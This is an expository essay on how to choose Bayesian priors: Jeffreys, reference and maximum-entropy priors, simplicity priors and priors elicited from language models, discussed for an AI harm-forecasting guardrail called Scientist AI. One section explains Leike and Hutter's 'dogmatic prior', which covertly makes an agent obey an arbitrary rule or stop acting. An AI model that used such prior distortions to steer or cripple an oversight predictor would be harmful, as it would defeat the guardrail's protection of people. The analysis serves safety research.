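For a harm rate $\theta$, $I(\theta) = 1/[\theta(1-\theta)]$, so Jeffreys' rule gives a Beta(½, ½) prior. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) notes that this prior is flat in $\arcsin(2\theta-1)$. In effect, the rule picks the scale on which the data are equally sensitive to the parameter everywhere and makes the prior flat on that scale. A French review, *Des specificites de l'approche bayesienne et de ses justifications en statistique inferentielle* (2014), describes the resulting prior as a convention and denies that it is optimal in the sense of containing the least prior information.

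### No harm in 100 trials

Suppose the engineer watches 100 trials and sees no harm. The uniform prior gives a posterior mean of 1/102 for the harm rate, and Jeffreys' prior gives 0.5/101, about half as much.

A third candidate is the Haldane prior, which the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1932. Its density is proportional to $1/[\theta(1-\theta)]$, which is flat in the log-odds of harm. Log-odds range from minus to plus infinity, so the area under this density is infinite, and the prior is called *improper*. An improper prior is not a probability distribution, but Bayes' rule often turns it into a posterior that is one. After 100 harmless trials, the Haldane prior still does not yield a proper posterior, because the area under $\theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{99}$ is infinite near zero. The usual answer of zero for the posterior mean is a limit. A Beta($\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon$) prior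 gives a posterior mean of $\varepsilon/(100+2\varepsilon)$, which approaches zero as $\varepsilon$ does. Jeffreys accepted the interpretation that all the probability falls on $\theta = 0$, but he dismissed the prior as too extreme.

Haldane's 1932 paper also proposed putting half the prior on the universal law that the action never causes harm and spreading the other half uniformly. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) works out this proposal in detail. A uniform prior alone gives the law zero probability, and no number of harmless trials can raise it. With Haldane's prior, the law has a probability of 101/102 after 100 harmless trials, and the probability of harm on the next trial is $(1/102)^2$, or 1/10,404.

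| Prior | Harm on the next trial | At least one harm in the next 101 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.98% | 50% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 0.50% | 29% |
| Haldane's improper prior, as a limit | 0 | 0 |
| Half on "never", half uniform | 0.01% | 0.5% |

A guardrail with a 1% threshold permits the next action under all four priors. A 0.1% threshold blocks it under the uniform and Jeffreys priors but permits it under the other two. Each of these priors has been proposed as a default for people without relevant information.

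### Reference priors

In 1979 the statistician José-Miguel Bernardo suggested a principle that would explain what makes a prior uninformative: choose the prior from which the data have the most to teach. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The formal definition of reference priors*, made it precise. For a model $\mathcal{M}$ and a prior $q$, the expected information is the average KL divergence of the posterior from the prior, weighted by how probable each dataset is under $q$:

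$$I\{q \mid \mathcal{M}\} = \int D\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q\big)\,p(x)\,dx$$

Now imagine $k$ independent repetitions of the whole experiment, written $\mathcal{M}^k$. As $k$ grows, they would eventually reveal the parameter, so the expected information measures everything that the prior leaves out. For a continuous parameter this quantity grows without limit, and the definition therefore compares priors by their differences. Let $\pi_0$ and $p_0$ be the priors $\pi$ and $p$ restricted to a closed, bounded set of parameter values and rescaled. The prior $\pi$ maximizes the missing information if, for every such set and every rival $p$ in the class of candidates,

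$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\Big(I\{\pi_0 \mid \mathcal{M}^k\} - I\{p_0 \mid \mathcal{M}^k\}\Big) \ge 0$$

A *reference prior* must satisfy this condition and also be *permissible*. A permissible prior must give a proper posterior for every possible dataset. That posterior must also be close to the posteriors from proper, truncated versions of the prior, on average over the data that those versions predict.

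For a single parameter in a well-behaved model, the reference prior is the same as Jeffreys' prior, which provides a rationale for the convention of using Jeffreys' prior. The reference prior for the harm rate is therefore also Beta(½, ½).

### Maximum entropy

The physicist Edwin Jaynes approached the problem from partial knowledge. His rule selects, among all distributions that satisfy the known constraints, the one with the highest entropy. For a finite list of possibilities, entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, and without constraints the rule returns equal probabilities. For a continuous parameter, the formula has to refer to a base measure $\pi_0$, as Wallstrom (2007), in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law*, explains:

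$$H(\pi, \pi_0) = -\int \pi(\theta)\,\log\frac{\pi(\theta)}{\pi_0(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

With no constraints, the maximum is at the base measure, $\pi = \pi_0$. The base measure must therefore already represent complete ignorance, so using maximum entropy still requires solving the problem that Laplace and Jeffreys were working on.

Constraints reduce the effect of the base measure but do not remove it. Suppose the engineer knows only that her prior mean should be 1%. With a flat base measure, the rule gives a density proportional to $e^{-100\theta}$, and her forecast after 100 harmless trials is about 0.50%. With Jeffreys' prior as the base measure, the same constraint and data give a forecast of about 0.33%.

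### Many unknowns

The rules can give very poor results when applied to several parameters at once. *Overall Objective Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2015) includes an example with 1,000 categories and three observations, two in one category and one in another. Jeffreys' rule in effect adds half an observation to every category, so the 998 empty categories together outweigh the data. The two categories that contain all the observations get a combined probability of 0.8%.

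Suppose an analyst measures each of $m$ unknown quantities once, with a normal error of variance 1. The Jeffreys prior is flat and gives a sensible posterior for each quantity separately. But as $m$ grows, the posterior for the average of their squares concentrates around the true value plus 2, because the measurement error raises the average squared measurement by 1 and the posterior variance adds another 1. Berger and his coauthors report that they know of no multivariable example in which they would recommend Jeffreys' rule.

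Their remedy is to let the reference prior depend on the question, so an analyst estimating the average square uses a different prior from one estimating the first quantity. Berger and colleagues defend this as necessary for good performance in repeated use. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) adds that the construction needs an ordering of the parameters, which is partly a subjective choice.

Question-dependent priors do not suit Scientist AI, because its Predictor has to answer every query from a single $P_0$, and answers computed from different priors may not fit any one probability distribution. The 2015 paper looks for single priors that work tolerably well for many questions. For the 1,000 categories, it suggests adding a thousandth of an observation to each, which gives the two occupied categories about 50% and 25%. The amount added depends on the number of categories, so someone still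 has to fix the list in advance.

### The plan of the experiment

Jeffreys' prior is computed from the Fisher information, which is an average over all the data that might have occurred. The prior therefore depends on the design of the experiment, and *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013) reports that some Bayesians object to this.

Suppose two engineers each see 99 harmless trials and then one harm. The first planned to run exactly 100 trials, and the second planned to continue until the first harm. The likelihood is proportional to $\theta(1-\theta)^{99}$ in both cases. For the first plan, Jeffreys' rule gives a Beta(½, ½) prior, and the forecast probability of harm on the next trial is 1.5/101, or 1.49%. For the second, the Fisher information is $1/[\theta^2(1-\theta)]$, so the prior is proportional to $\theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$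 and the forecast is 1/100.5, or 0.995%. A guardrail at 1% therefore blocks the action for the first engineer and permits it for the second, although they observed the same events and differ only in their stopping plans.

Defenders reply that a reference prior is meant as a default for a specified experiment, not as a belief about the action. They judge it by how often its conclusions would be right if people used it repeatedly in such experiments. This aim is coherent, but it requires an experiment with a known design, and the records in Scientist AI's dataset come from many sources that no one designed as an experiment.

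### Improper priors

Rules for choosing priors often produce improper ones, because weight spread evenly over an unbounded scale has an infinite total. In 1972 Mervyn Stone and Philip Dawid found that improper priors can give different answers to the same question, and in 1973 they and James Zidek published an analysis of these *marginalization paradoxes*.

In one example, two machines with failure rates $\theta\varphi$ and $\varphi$ fail after times $X$ and $Y$, and the aim is to estimate $\theta$. An analyst with a flat prior on $\varphi$ and a proper prior $\pi(\theta)$ uses both lifetimes. According to the calculation in *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017), her posterior depends only on the ratio $z = y/x$ and is proportional to $\theta\,\pi(\theta)/(\theta+z)^3$. A colleague sees only the ratio, whose distribution does not depend on $\varphi$. His posterior, which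 *Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018) derives, is proportional to $\theta\,\pi(\theta)/(\theta+z)^2$.

Let $\theta$ be either 1 or 10, with equal prior probability, and let the machines fail after equal times, so $z = 1$. She gives $\theta = 1$ a probability of 94%, and he gives it 75%. No change to his prior for $\theta$ would make them agree for every $z$.

The scale-invariant prior $1/\varphi$ removes the conflict in this example, but the general dispute was harder to settle. Jaynes argued that the two analysts had different prior information and that a careful use of limits would show it. Wallstrom points out that both sides treated an improper prior as a stand-in for a sequence of proper ones and disagreed only about how to take the limit. Jaynes wanted the posteriors to converge for each fixed dataset, while Stone wanted them to converge on average over the datasets that the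 proper priors predict. Stone's version eliminates the paradox, which cannot arise with proper priors, but such limits seem to exist only for a narrow range of simple problems.

Improper priors also cause a problem when comparing models, because they have no natural normalizing constant. The constant cancels within one model but multiplies the odds between models, so the analyst could obtain any odds by changing it. A very wide proper prior has a similar problem, because the odds depend on its width. Suppose one theory predicts that a quantity is exactly 0, another allows any value between $-A$ and $A$ with equal probability, and a measurement with standard error 1 comes out at 3. With $A = 10$, the data favor the second theory by about 11 to 1. With $A = 1000$, they favor the first by about 9 to 1. *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (2022) warns that priors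 that are uninformative for estimation become highly informative for choosing between models. Statisticians avoid this by using carefully chosen proper priors for any parameter that the models do not share, but choosing them requires the judgment that the rule was meant to replace.

### The subjectivist case

Subjective Bayesians, such as Bruno de Finetti and Dennis Lindley, object to choosing priors by rule. They hold that a probability is a particular person's degree of belief, and that a person with relevant knowledge should use that knowledge. The analyst who started from Beta(1, 99) would discard his experience by adopting Beta(½, ½).

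In practice, the choice among default priors may matter little. Kamary and Robert (2014), in *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors*, reexamined four examples that critics had used to show the dangers of default priors, and found the posteriors broadly stable across defaults. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the compromise view that any reasonable default will usually do, but that when the defaults disagree, subjective information is probably crucial. By that standard, the engineer with 100 harmless trials and a 0.1% threshold needs more information about the action, which no rule for choosing a prior can supply.

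In *Bayes, Jeffreys, Prior Distributions and the Philosophy of Statistics*, Gelman (2010) writes that he came to prefer weakly informative priors after finding that seemingly uninformative ones could have strong, unwanted effects. Weakly informative priors exclude absurd values but otherwise have little influence on the posterior.

### Sets of priors

An analyst who cannot justify a single prior can update every prior in a set and report the range of the resulting forecasts, as in *robust Bayesian analysis* and the theory of *imprecise probability*. In a model by the statistician Peter Walley, the set contains every Beta($st$, $s(1-t)$) with $t$ between 0 and 1, where the fixed number $s$ is how many trials the prior counts for. Before any data, the forecast probability of harm on the next trial ranges from 0 to 1. After 100 harmless trials, it ranges from 0 to $s/(s+100)$.

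With $s = 1$ the upper end is 0.99%, and with $s = 2$ it is 1.96%. A guardrail that compares the upper end with a 1% threshold permits the action in the first case and blocks it in the second. Removing the limit on $s$ does not help, because the set then always includes priors so concentrated that the data barely move them, and the range stays at 0 to 1 however much data is collected. The choice of set therefore has to be justified too.

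The range carries information that a single forecast hides. In the incident-log example, an operator who read "0.95% to 2.75%" would learn that the answer depends on whether the log is complete, which the analysts disagreed about and could not settle from the log itself. Reporting a range would also change what a Predictor trains towards. Once someone has fixed the set, each end of the range has one correct value, but no single number between them is the correct forecast.

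### Rules for an open-ended set of theories

Jeffreys' rule needs a family of models with smoothly varying parameters, because it differentiates the likelihood. Berger and colleagues likewise define reference priors for a continuous parameter, with extensions to several. These rules can set priors for constants within a theory, but they do not assign probabilities to the programs that make up Scientist AI's hypothesis space.

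Indifference fails because equal positive probabilities for infinitely many mutually exclusive theories add up to infinity. This argument applies to the causal models of Bengio and colleagues, since their space contains infinite lists of incompatible models. Not all the models in the space exclude one another, because two programs can express the same model and both be true.

An improper flat prior over such a list can give misleading probabilities whatever the true value is. In an example that Berger and colleagues take from Fraser, Monette and Ng, the unknown $\theta$ is a positive integer, and the observation $x$ is equally likely to be $\theta/2$ rounded down, $2\theta$ or $2\theta+1$. The values $2x$, $2x+1$, and $x/2$ rounded down then fit $x$ equally well, so the flat prior gives the two larger values a combined probability of 2/3. But $\theta$ is one of those two only when $x$ is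 $\theta/2$ rounded down, which happens one time in three. A prior proportional to $1/\theta$ corrects the error.

The weights must therefore shrink along the list. Robert and colleagues note that Jeffreys suggested prior weights of $2^{-m}$ or $6/(\pi^2 m^2)$ for a scientific law of complexity $m$. He chose these formulas because their sums converge, and he admitted that $m$ was hard to define. For $m = 20$, the second weight is about 1,600 times the first. Maximum entropy also yields shrinking weights, in the form of a description-length prior, if the average length of a program is fixed, but somebody has to choose that average and the language.

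In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk for the AI safety organization FAR.AI, Bengio (2025) presents the posterior as the training target, "assuming somebody gives us a fairly uninformed flat prior". The prior cannot be flat over all theories, for the reason just given, and LawZero's example of a suitable prior favors short programs. It also cannot be flat over the answers to all questions, since three mutually exclusive statements cannot each have probability one half. The phrase makes sense as loose shorthand for the neutral prior that Bengio and colleagues later asked for, which spreads its probability widely and which nobody has tilted towards a preferred outcome. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(1, 99) both fit that description for a harm rate, so the description does not determine which to use.

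## Simplicity priors and the language in which theories are written

Since the prior weights have to shrink along an infinite list of theories, someone has to choose how to order the list. The most popular order is by length. Bengio, for example, suggests a prior proportional to $2^{-L}$ for a theory of $L$ bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, which gives a numerical form to Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. But a theory's length depends on the language it is written in, and changing the language can reverse which of two theories is shorter.

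### From coin tosses to a universal prior

The factor $2^{-L}$ is the probability that $L$ tosses of a fair coin, with heads written as 1 and tails as 0, spell out a particular program of $L$ bits. If no complete program is the beginning of another, a run of tosses can start with at most one program, so the weights of all programs add up to at most 1.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff built a theory of prediction on this idea. It uses a *universal machine*, a computer that can run every program that any other computer can run. The prior probability of a string of bits $x$ is the probability that the machine $U$ prints something beginning with $x$ when its input is random. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) writes it as

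$$P_U(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-|p|}$$

where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ and $x*$ stands for any output that starts with $x$. The forecast probability that the next bit is $a$ is $P_U(xa)/P_U(x)$. A string of a thousand zeros is fairly probable because a short program prints it, while a typical string of a thousand random bits has no program much shorter than itself.

The guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* describes the formula as a compromise between Occam's razor and Epicurus's principle that one should keep every explanation that is consistent with the data. The sum includes every program that prints $x$ and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can calculate the sum exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far will ever print $x$.

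### The invariance theorem

Solomonoff's prior depends on the machine $U$, but a theorem limits how much. Let $V$ be another universal machine. Since $U$ can imitate $V$, there is a fixed string $t$, a translator, such that $U$ given $t$ followed by $p$ does whatever $V$ does given $p$. Write $K_U(x)$ for the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ on $U$, and $c$ for the length of $t$. Putting $t$ in front of the shortest program for $V$ gives a program for $U$, so

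$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

The same argument with the machines exchanged gives $K_V(x) \le K_U(x) + c'$, where $c'$ is the length of the translator in the other direction. So for every $x$, the two lengths differ by at most the length of the longer translator. Similarly, each program $p$ that adds $2^{-|p|}$ to $P_V(x)$ adds at least $2^{-|p|-c}$ to $P_U(x)$, so $P_U(x) \ge 2^{-c}P_V(x)$. *Law without law* (2017) reports that researchers use these inequalities to justify picking any universal machine and defining everything in terms of it.

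Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that, under the theorem, the difference in description length per bit between any two fixed machines goes to zero as strings get longer. But for any fixed string, a suitable choice of machines can make the difference as large as one likes. Similarly, when a computable process generates the data, the forecasts from any universal machine approach the true probabilities with probability 1, but this doesn't determine how close two machines' forecasts are at any given point.

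### Thirty bits

Suppose one theory predicts that a new action will certainly cause harm, and another predicts that it will cause none. The two theories are equally long in one language, but the harm theory is 30 bits longer in another. A simplicity prior based on the first language gives them even odds, while one based on the second gives odds of $2^{30}$ to 1, or about a billion to one, against harm. If a language has 1,024 words, all encoded with the same number of bits, each word takes 10 bits, so a 30-bit difference is only three words.

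Data may offset this difference in the prior. If each observation is about 7% more probable under the harm theory than under its rival, it favors the harm theory by 0.1 bit, and 300 observations bring the odds back to even. A guardrail with a 1% threshold would permit the action for the first 233 observations and block it from the 234th. In the language that gives both theories the same length, the guardrail would block the action from the start.

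If the theories disagree only about the action itself, no number of observations changes the odds, as with the agent's first use of a new tool. The large size of the theories doesn't change the odds either. If two models of the world each take eight million bits but differ in only one clause, everything they share cancels from the odds.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the standard example in 1955. Call a thing *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but the first implies that emeralds first examined from 2030 on will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

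An English speaker will say that "emeralds are green if examined before 2030 and blue otherwise" is a more complicated rule than "emeralds are green", since it mentions a date. But another language could have the basic words "grue", for things that are green if examined before 2030 and blue otherwise, and "bleen", for the reverse. In that language, "green" means "grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise", so the rule about green is the more complicated one. If the definition takes 30 bits in either language, the prior odds are a billion to one in favor of green in English and in favor of grue in the other language, and examining emeralds before 2030 will not change these odds. The translator between the languages consists of these definitions, so the disagreement is within the constant that the invariance theorem allows.

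The same construction applies to an action that has been harmless in every test. "It is harmless" and "it is harmless until release and harmful afterwards" fit the test results equally well.

A designer who wants to be neutral could average over the two languages with equal weight. The two rules about emeralds then get the same prior by symmetry. If they are the only candidates, the forecast for an emerald first examined in 2030 is 50% green and 50% blue, even after a million green ones. To get a forecast that favors either color, the designer has to give one language more weight.

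### The search for a natural machine

Some universal machines look so contrived that one would like a principle for excluding them. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives an example using a string $s$ of a million coin tosses. An ordinary universal machine gives $s$ a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Another machine prints $s$ if its first input bit is 0 and otherwise passes the rest of the input to the ordinary machine. This second machine is also universal, but it gives $s$ a probability above one half.

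The contrived machine can imitate the ordinary one with a one-bit translator, but the ordinary machine needs a translator of about a million bits to imitate the contrived one. Müller's idea was that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. He considered a random walk over universal machines. After a machine reads one random bit, it treats the rest of its input exactly as some machine would, and if that machine is also universal, the walk moves to it. The long-run share of time the walk spends at each machine could then serve as that machine's natural weight.

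Müller shows that no such shares exist by constructing an endless chain of universal machines, each of which imitates a slightly altered copy of itself with a probability that rises quickly towards 1. A walk that enters the chain has at least a 28.9% chance of following it forever, so it does not settle into any fixed pattern. Some smaller sets of machines do have long-run shares, but renaming all of such a set's outputs produces another set that is just as good.

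Müller concludes that every similar attempt will fail for this reason. To measure the complexity of a gas's state, for example, a physicist has to encode it as a string, and nothing about the gas determines whether positions or velocities come first. Grue is the same kind of renaming, since it swaps "green" and "blue" when an emerald is first examined in 2030 or later.

Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from a reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, object that somebody then has to choose the reference machine.

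### What a bad machine does to an agent

Leike and Hutter also show how much harm a bad choice can do, using AIXI, an idealized agent Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI has a universal prior over all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, giving less weight to later rewards.

Their *dogmatic prior* can make AIXI follow almost any rule of conduct $\pi$, for instance "do nothing". Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal prior over environments, and let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves as $\xi$ predicts while the agent obeys $\pi$ but gives no reward forever once the agent disobeys. The new prior is

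$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$$

The prior is still universal, since it gives every computable environment some weight. While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so the odds of $\nu$ to $\xi$ stay at 1 to $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent remains 99% sure that disobedience would end all reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent expects less than 0.01 from disobeying, and it will obey as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying.

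The distortion can be small measured in bits. The machine behind this prior needs at most 7 extra bits to run the original one, according to Leike and Hutter's table of translator lengths. The translator in the other direction must include a description of $\pi$.

A bad prior harms a passive predictor much less than it harms AIXI. On a deterministic computable sequence, the number of wrong predictions by Solomonoff's method is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest program for the sequence, so changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. The predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, and a false hypothesis loses weight each time it predicts the wrong bit. AIXI, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. It learns to predict the rewards of its own behavior correctly, but this gives it no evidence about the punishment it never risks.

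Leike and Hutter illustrate the difference with an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly. If the policy $\pi$ gets every third bit right, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI's average reward at 1/3, which is worse than guessing at random. If AIXI maximizes only the next reward, the threat of later punishment doesn't affect its guesses, and it succeeds.

They also construct an *indifference prior* for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps. The machine scrambles the agent's first $m$ actions with random bits from the program, so nothing the agent does affects what it sees, and every course of action is equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXI*tl*, a version of the agent with limited computing time and program length, from acting at all.

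These results also undermine a proposed measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. For a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, with no counterpart to the invariance theorem.

Exploration can help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter warn that one such remedy requires the agent to try actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

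The Scientist AI Predictor is closer to the passive case, since it does not choose actions to earn rewards. But once it serves as a guardrail, its forecasts help determine which outcomes anyone observes. If the prior wrongly predicts harm from an action, the guardrail blocks the action, so no one sees the outcome that would correct the forecast. A wrong prediction of safety does get corrected, but by the harm that occurs when the guardrail permits the action.

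### Whether success at prediction justifies Occam's razor

A defender could say that the choice of machine matters less than the general preference for simplicity, and that a proof supports this preference. Solomonoff's predictors favor continuations with short descriptions. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that they converge to the truth under the mild condition that the process behind the data is *effective*, meaning that a program can approximate the process's probabilities ever more closely from below. This seems to imply that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

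Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, argues that the proof does not support this conclusion. He relies on Wood, Sunehag and Hutter's theorem that the Solomonoff predictors, one for each universal machine, are exactly the Bayesian averages over all effective hypotheses with effective, positive prior weights. Choosing a machine is therefore the same as choosing a prior. The $\ln(1/w)$ bound guarantees convergence when the true hypothesis has positive weight $w$, whether or not the weights favor short descriptions. The proof shows that predictors that assume an effective process do well when the process is effective.

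His 2026 chapter adds that the coin in Solomonoff's construction need not be fair. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time yields the same set of predictors, but it gives a program of twenty 1s a weight of 0.12 and a program of ten 0s a weight of one in ten billion. The preference for short programs therefore depends on how these predictors are described.

Every prior over programs satisfies a weak form of Occam's razor, because its weights have a finite sum and so very long programs must get very little weight. But this doesn't determine how the prior ranks the first billion programs, or any other finite set.

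Solomonoff first regarded the dependence on the machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective choice of machine. As Sterkenburg recounts, he later accepted that the choice was subjective and unavoidable, and saw it as a way to include prior information. He also defended his predictor as a "gold standard", an ideal that real systems can approach with more computing power but never reach.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that defenders of Solomonoff prediction cannot combine their usual answers to two objections. They answer the objection that the prior depends on the choice of language by pointing out that different universal priors converge in the limit, and they answer the objection that these priors are uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations. But no computable approximation behaves in the limit as the universal priors do.

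An argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that every predictor a computer can run, including any trained neural network, misses some computable pattern. For any such predictor, we can build a sequence by always adding a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. A program can generate this sequence because it can run the predictor. The predictor incurs a log loss of at least one bit at every step, while a forecaster who knew the program would incur none.

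A more modest defense is that a particular preference for simplicity happens to suit the world. In a 2025 paper that Sterkenburg discusses, Mingard and colleagues set the parameters of a neural network at random and recorded which true-or-false function it computed. The probability of a function fell roughly as $2^{-\tilde K}$, where $\tilde K$ is its complexity as measured by Lempel–Ziv compression. The result changed little when they drew the parameters differently or used other measures of complexity. If real data are simple in the same sense, this would help explain why such networks do well on examples outside their training data.

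Sterkenburg agrees that the finding may be important but sees no reason to treat this compressor as a stand-in for a universal one. He would rather ask which kinds of data the preference is appropriate for. That is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for pictures, medical records and accident reports.

### What counts as a word

LawZero's researchers cite the generality of natural language, mathematics and code in support of realizability. This generality does not determine how long each theory is, since every universal language can express the same programs.

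Suppose a simplicity prior counts each word in a theory as 10 bits. "Infectious particles made only of protein cause scrapie" is then 50 bits longer than "prions cause scrapie", which lowers its prior weight by a factor of about a quadrillion. The biologist Stanley Prusiner introduced the word "prion" in 1982. The disease in sheep did not change, but a prior that measured length in words would have made the theory far more probable once dictionaries included the new term. A designer could count the definitions of a theory's terms as part of its length, but the definitions use words too, and somebody has to decide which words can be used without adding a definition.

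Similar choices arise in code and in language models. A program that calls a standard library is much shorter than one that spells out the same calculation, so a prior that favors short programs depends on what people chose to put in the library. Language models divide text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and engineers usually build the list of tokens from the most common strings in a sample of text. A rare term then takes more tokens than a common one, even if the two are equally simple to define.

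Goodman's own answer to his riddle supports the use of human language. He held that we should prefer "green" to "grue" because people have long used "green" in predictions. On this view, existing vocabulary is a good starting point because it has already helped people make predictions.

Bengio relies on something similar when he suggests that the system could describe a known theory by citing the paper or encyclopedia entry that contains it. In a library of 100 million documents, a citation takes about 27 bits, while a new theory of 200 words takes 2,000 bits. He sees this as an advantage because the system would be less likely to overlook existing theories. He also wants to encourage readable theories so that people can inspect them. Both aims are sensible, but being easy to check does not make a theory more likely to be true.

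The record of human language also brings evidence into the prior. Scientists coin words and publish theories partly because of what they have observed, and the dataset may contain the same observations. The posterior would then count those observations twice, once in the prior through the theory's short name and again in the likelihood. Citing a refuted theory takes as few words as citing a confirmed one, so the data have to rule it out.

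The record helps least with a hazard that nobody has met before. Such a hazard has no name and no entry there to cite, so its description is long and its prior weight is small, and there are few observations to offset this. Bengio and colleagues' claim that the prior will favor theories without hidden agendas also depends on the choice of language.

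## Language model probabilities as priors over scientific theories

A designer could extract a prior from a pretrained language model instead of writing one by hand. Such a model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. It assigns a probability to any string of words, including theories that nobody has put into code, and its probabilities reflect much of what people have written about the world. The probability of a theory is different from the probability of the text that states it, and there are several ways to derive the first from the second.

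### Three ways to extract a prior

The most direct way uses the text itself. If a theory $h$ consists of the tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_L$, its prior weight is the probability that the model would produce them in that order:

$$P_0(h) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

The negative base-2 logarithm of this product is the length of the text in an efficient code, so this is a description-length prior whose code comes from the training text.

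A designer can also ask the model how probable the theory is. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, put the same question to a model several times and offer five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", with scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They treat the scores as fractions of successes in imaginary trials. If the starting point is Beta($a$, $b$), then $n$ answers with scores $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ give the prior

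$$\text{Beta}\Big(a + \sum_i s_i,\; b + \sum_i (1 - s_i)\Big)$$

Eight answers of "maybe false" and two of "definitely false" add 2 to $a$ and 8 to $b$. A hundred answers in the same proportions add 20 and 80, which makes the prior much narrower even though the model has no more information. For an unknown number, we can prompt the model for a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ and use the normal distribution $N(\mu, \sigma^2)$ as the prior.

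The third way uses the language model to propose hypotheses. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, gives it a description $t$ of a problem and has it write candidate models $m$, each a small program that assigns probabilities to the data $x$. Bayes' rule says

$$p(m \mid x, t) \propto p(m \mid t)\,p(x \mid m)$$

The candidates already appear with frequencies given by $p(m \mid t)$, so the sampling takes care of the prior. Each of the $K$ candidates then needs a weight for its likelihood only:

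$$w_k = \frac{p(x \mid m^{(k)})}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p(x \mid m^{(j)})}$$

If the language model generates the true theory 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 samples will not include it. If they don't, reweighting those samples with more data cannot add it.

### Comparisons with other priors

The measured gains from language models' priors are small and uneven. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, studied linear regression, which predicts a quantity such as a house price from a weighted sum of features. They asked language models for a mean and standard deviation for each weight, then fitted the regression to small samples. They compared the priors from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the best conventional prior centered on zero, using 18 outside problems selected by a fixed rule. With 20 observations, Gemini's priors reduced prediction error by 1.7% to 7.4%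 on six problems, made little difference on eight, and raised it by 8.8% to 57% on four.

The useful information came from the feature names. When Zou and Liu replaced them with labels such as "feature_1", Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 returned a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every weight.

Agarwal and colleagues examined AutoDiscovery, a system that searches datasets for surprising results. It asks a language model to score a hypothesis before and after a test, and they counted a result as surprising if the average score changed by at least 0.3. The original system uses the same prior throughout a search, even when earlier results already imply the new one. In experiments with GPT-5-mini across five subject areas, each run covered 200 hypotheses and produced about 85 surprising results. Adding the 25 most similar earlier results to the prompt reduced that count by about 32. Adding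 all earlier results reduced it by only 28, although an ideal Bayesian would not expect to forecast worse with more evidence.

These counts compare the model's prior with its own posterior, so they test its consistency, not its accuracy. In a separate study, neuroscience experts agreed that earlier results were informative about 13 of 44 supposedly surprising hypotheses, and social science experts agreed for 8 of 32.

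Choi and O'Hagan (2026), in *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors*, use an AI system's predictions as imaginary data, much as the Beta(1, 99) prior was equivalent to 98 extra harmless trials. In one experiment, GPT 5.5 estimated the probabilities of six skin diseases for 235 patients whose diagnoses the researchers withheld. A small neural network learned from these estimates and from 58 patients with known diagnoses. At the best setting, the estimates raised its accuracy on other patients by 1.5 percentage points. The gain was 4.9 points when Choi and O'Hagan first used the known diagnoses to correct the estimates.

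Uncorrected predictions can also ruin an analysis. In a test on yeast genes, Choi and O'Hagan gave predictions from a specialized network, not a language model, the same total weight as the real measurements. The resulting 90% intervals for the 25th percentile of gene activity almost never contained the true value. In a similar test on incomes, the intervals became less reliable as the sample grew from 250 people to 1,000. More data could not overcome the prior because its weight grew in step with the sample. The correction brought both sets of intervals back to roughly the intended reliability, but it requires known answers to comparable questions, which nobody has for a new kind of hazard.

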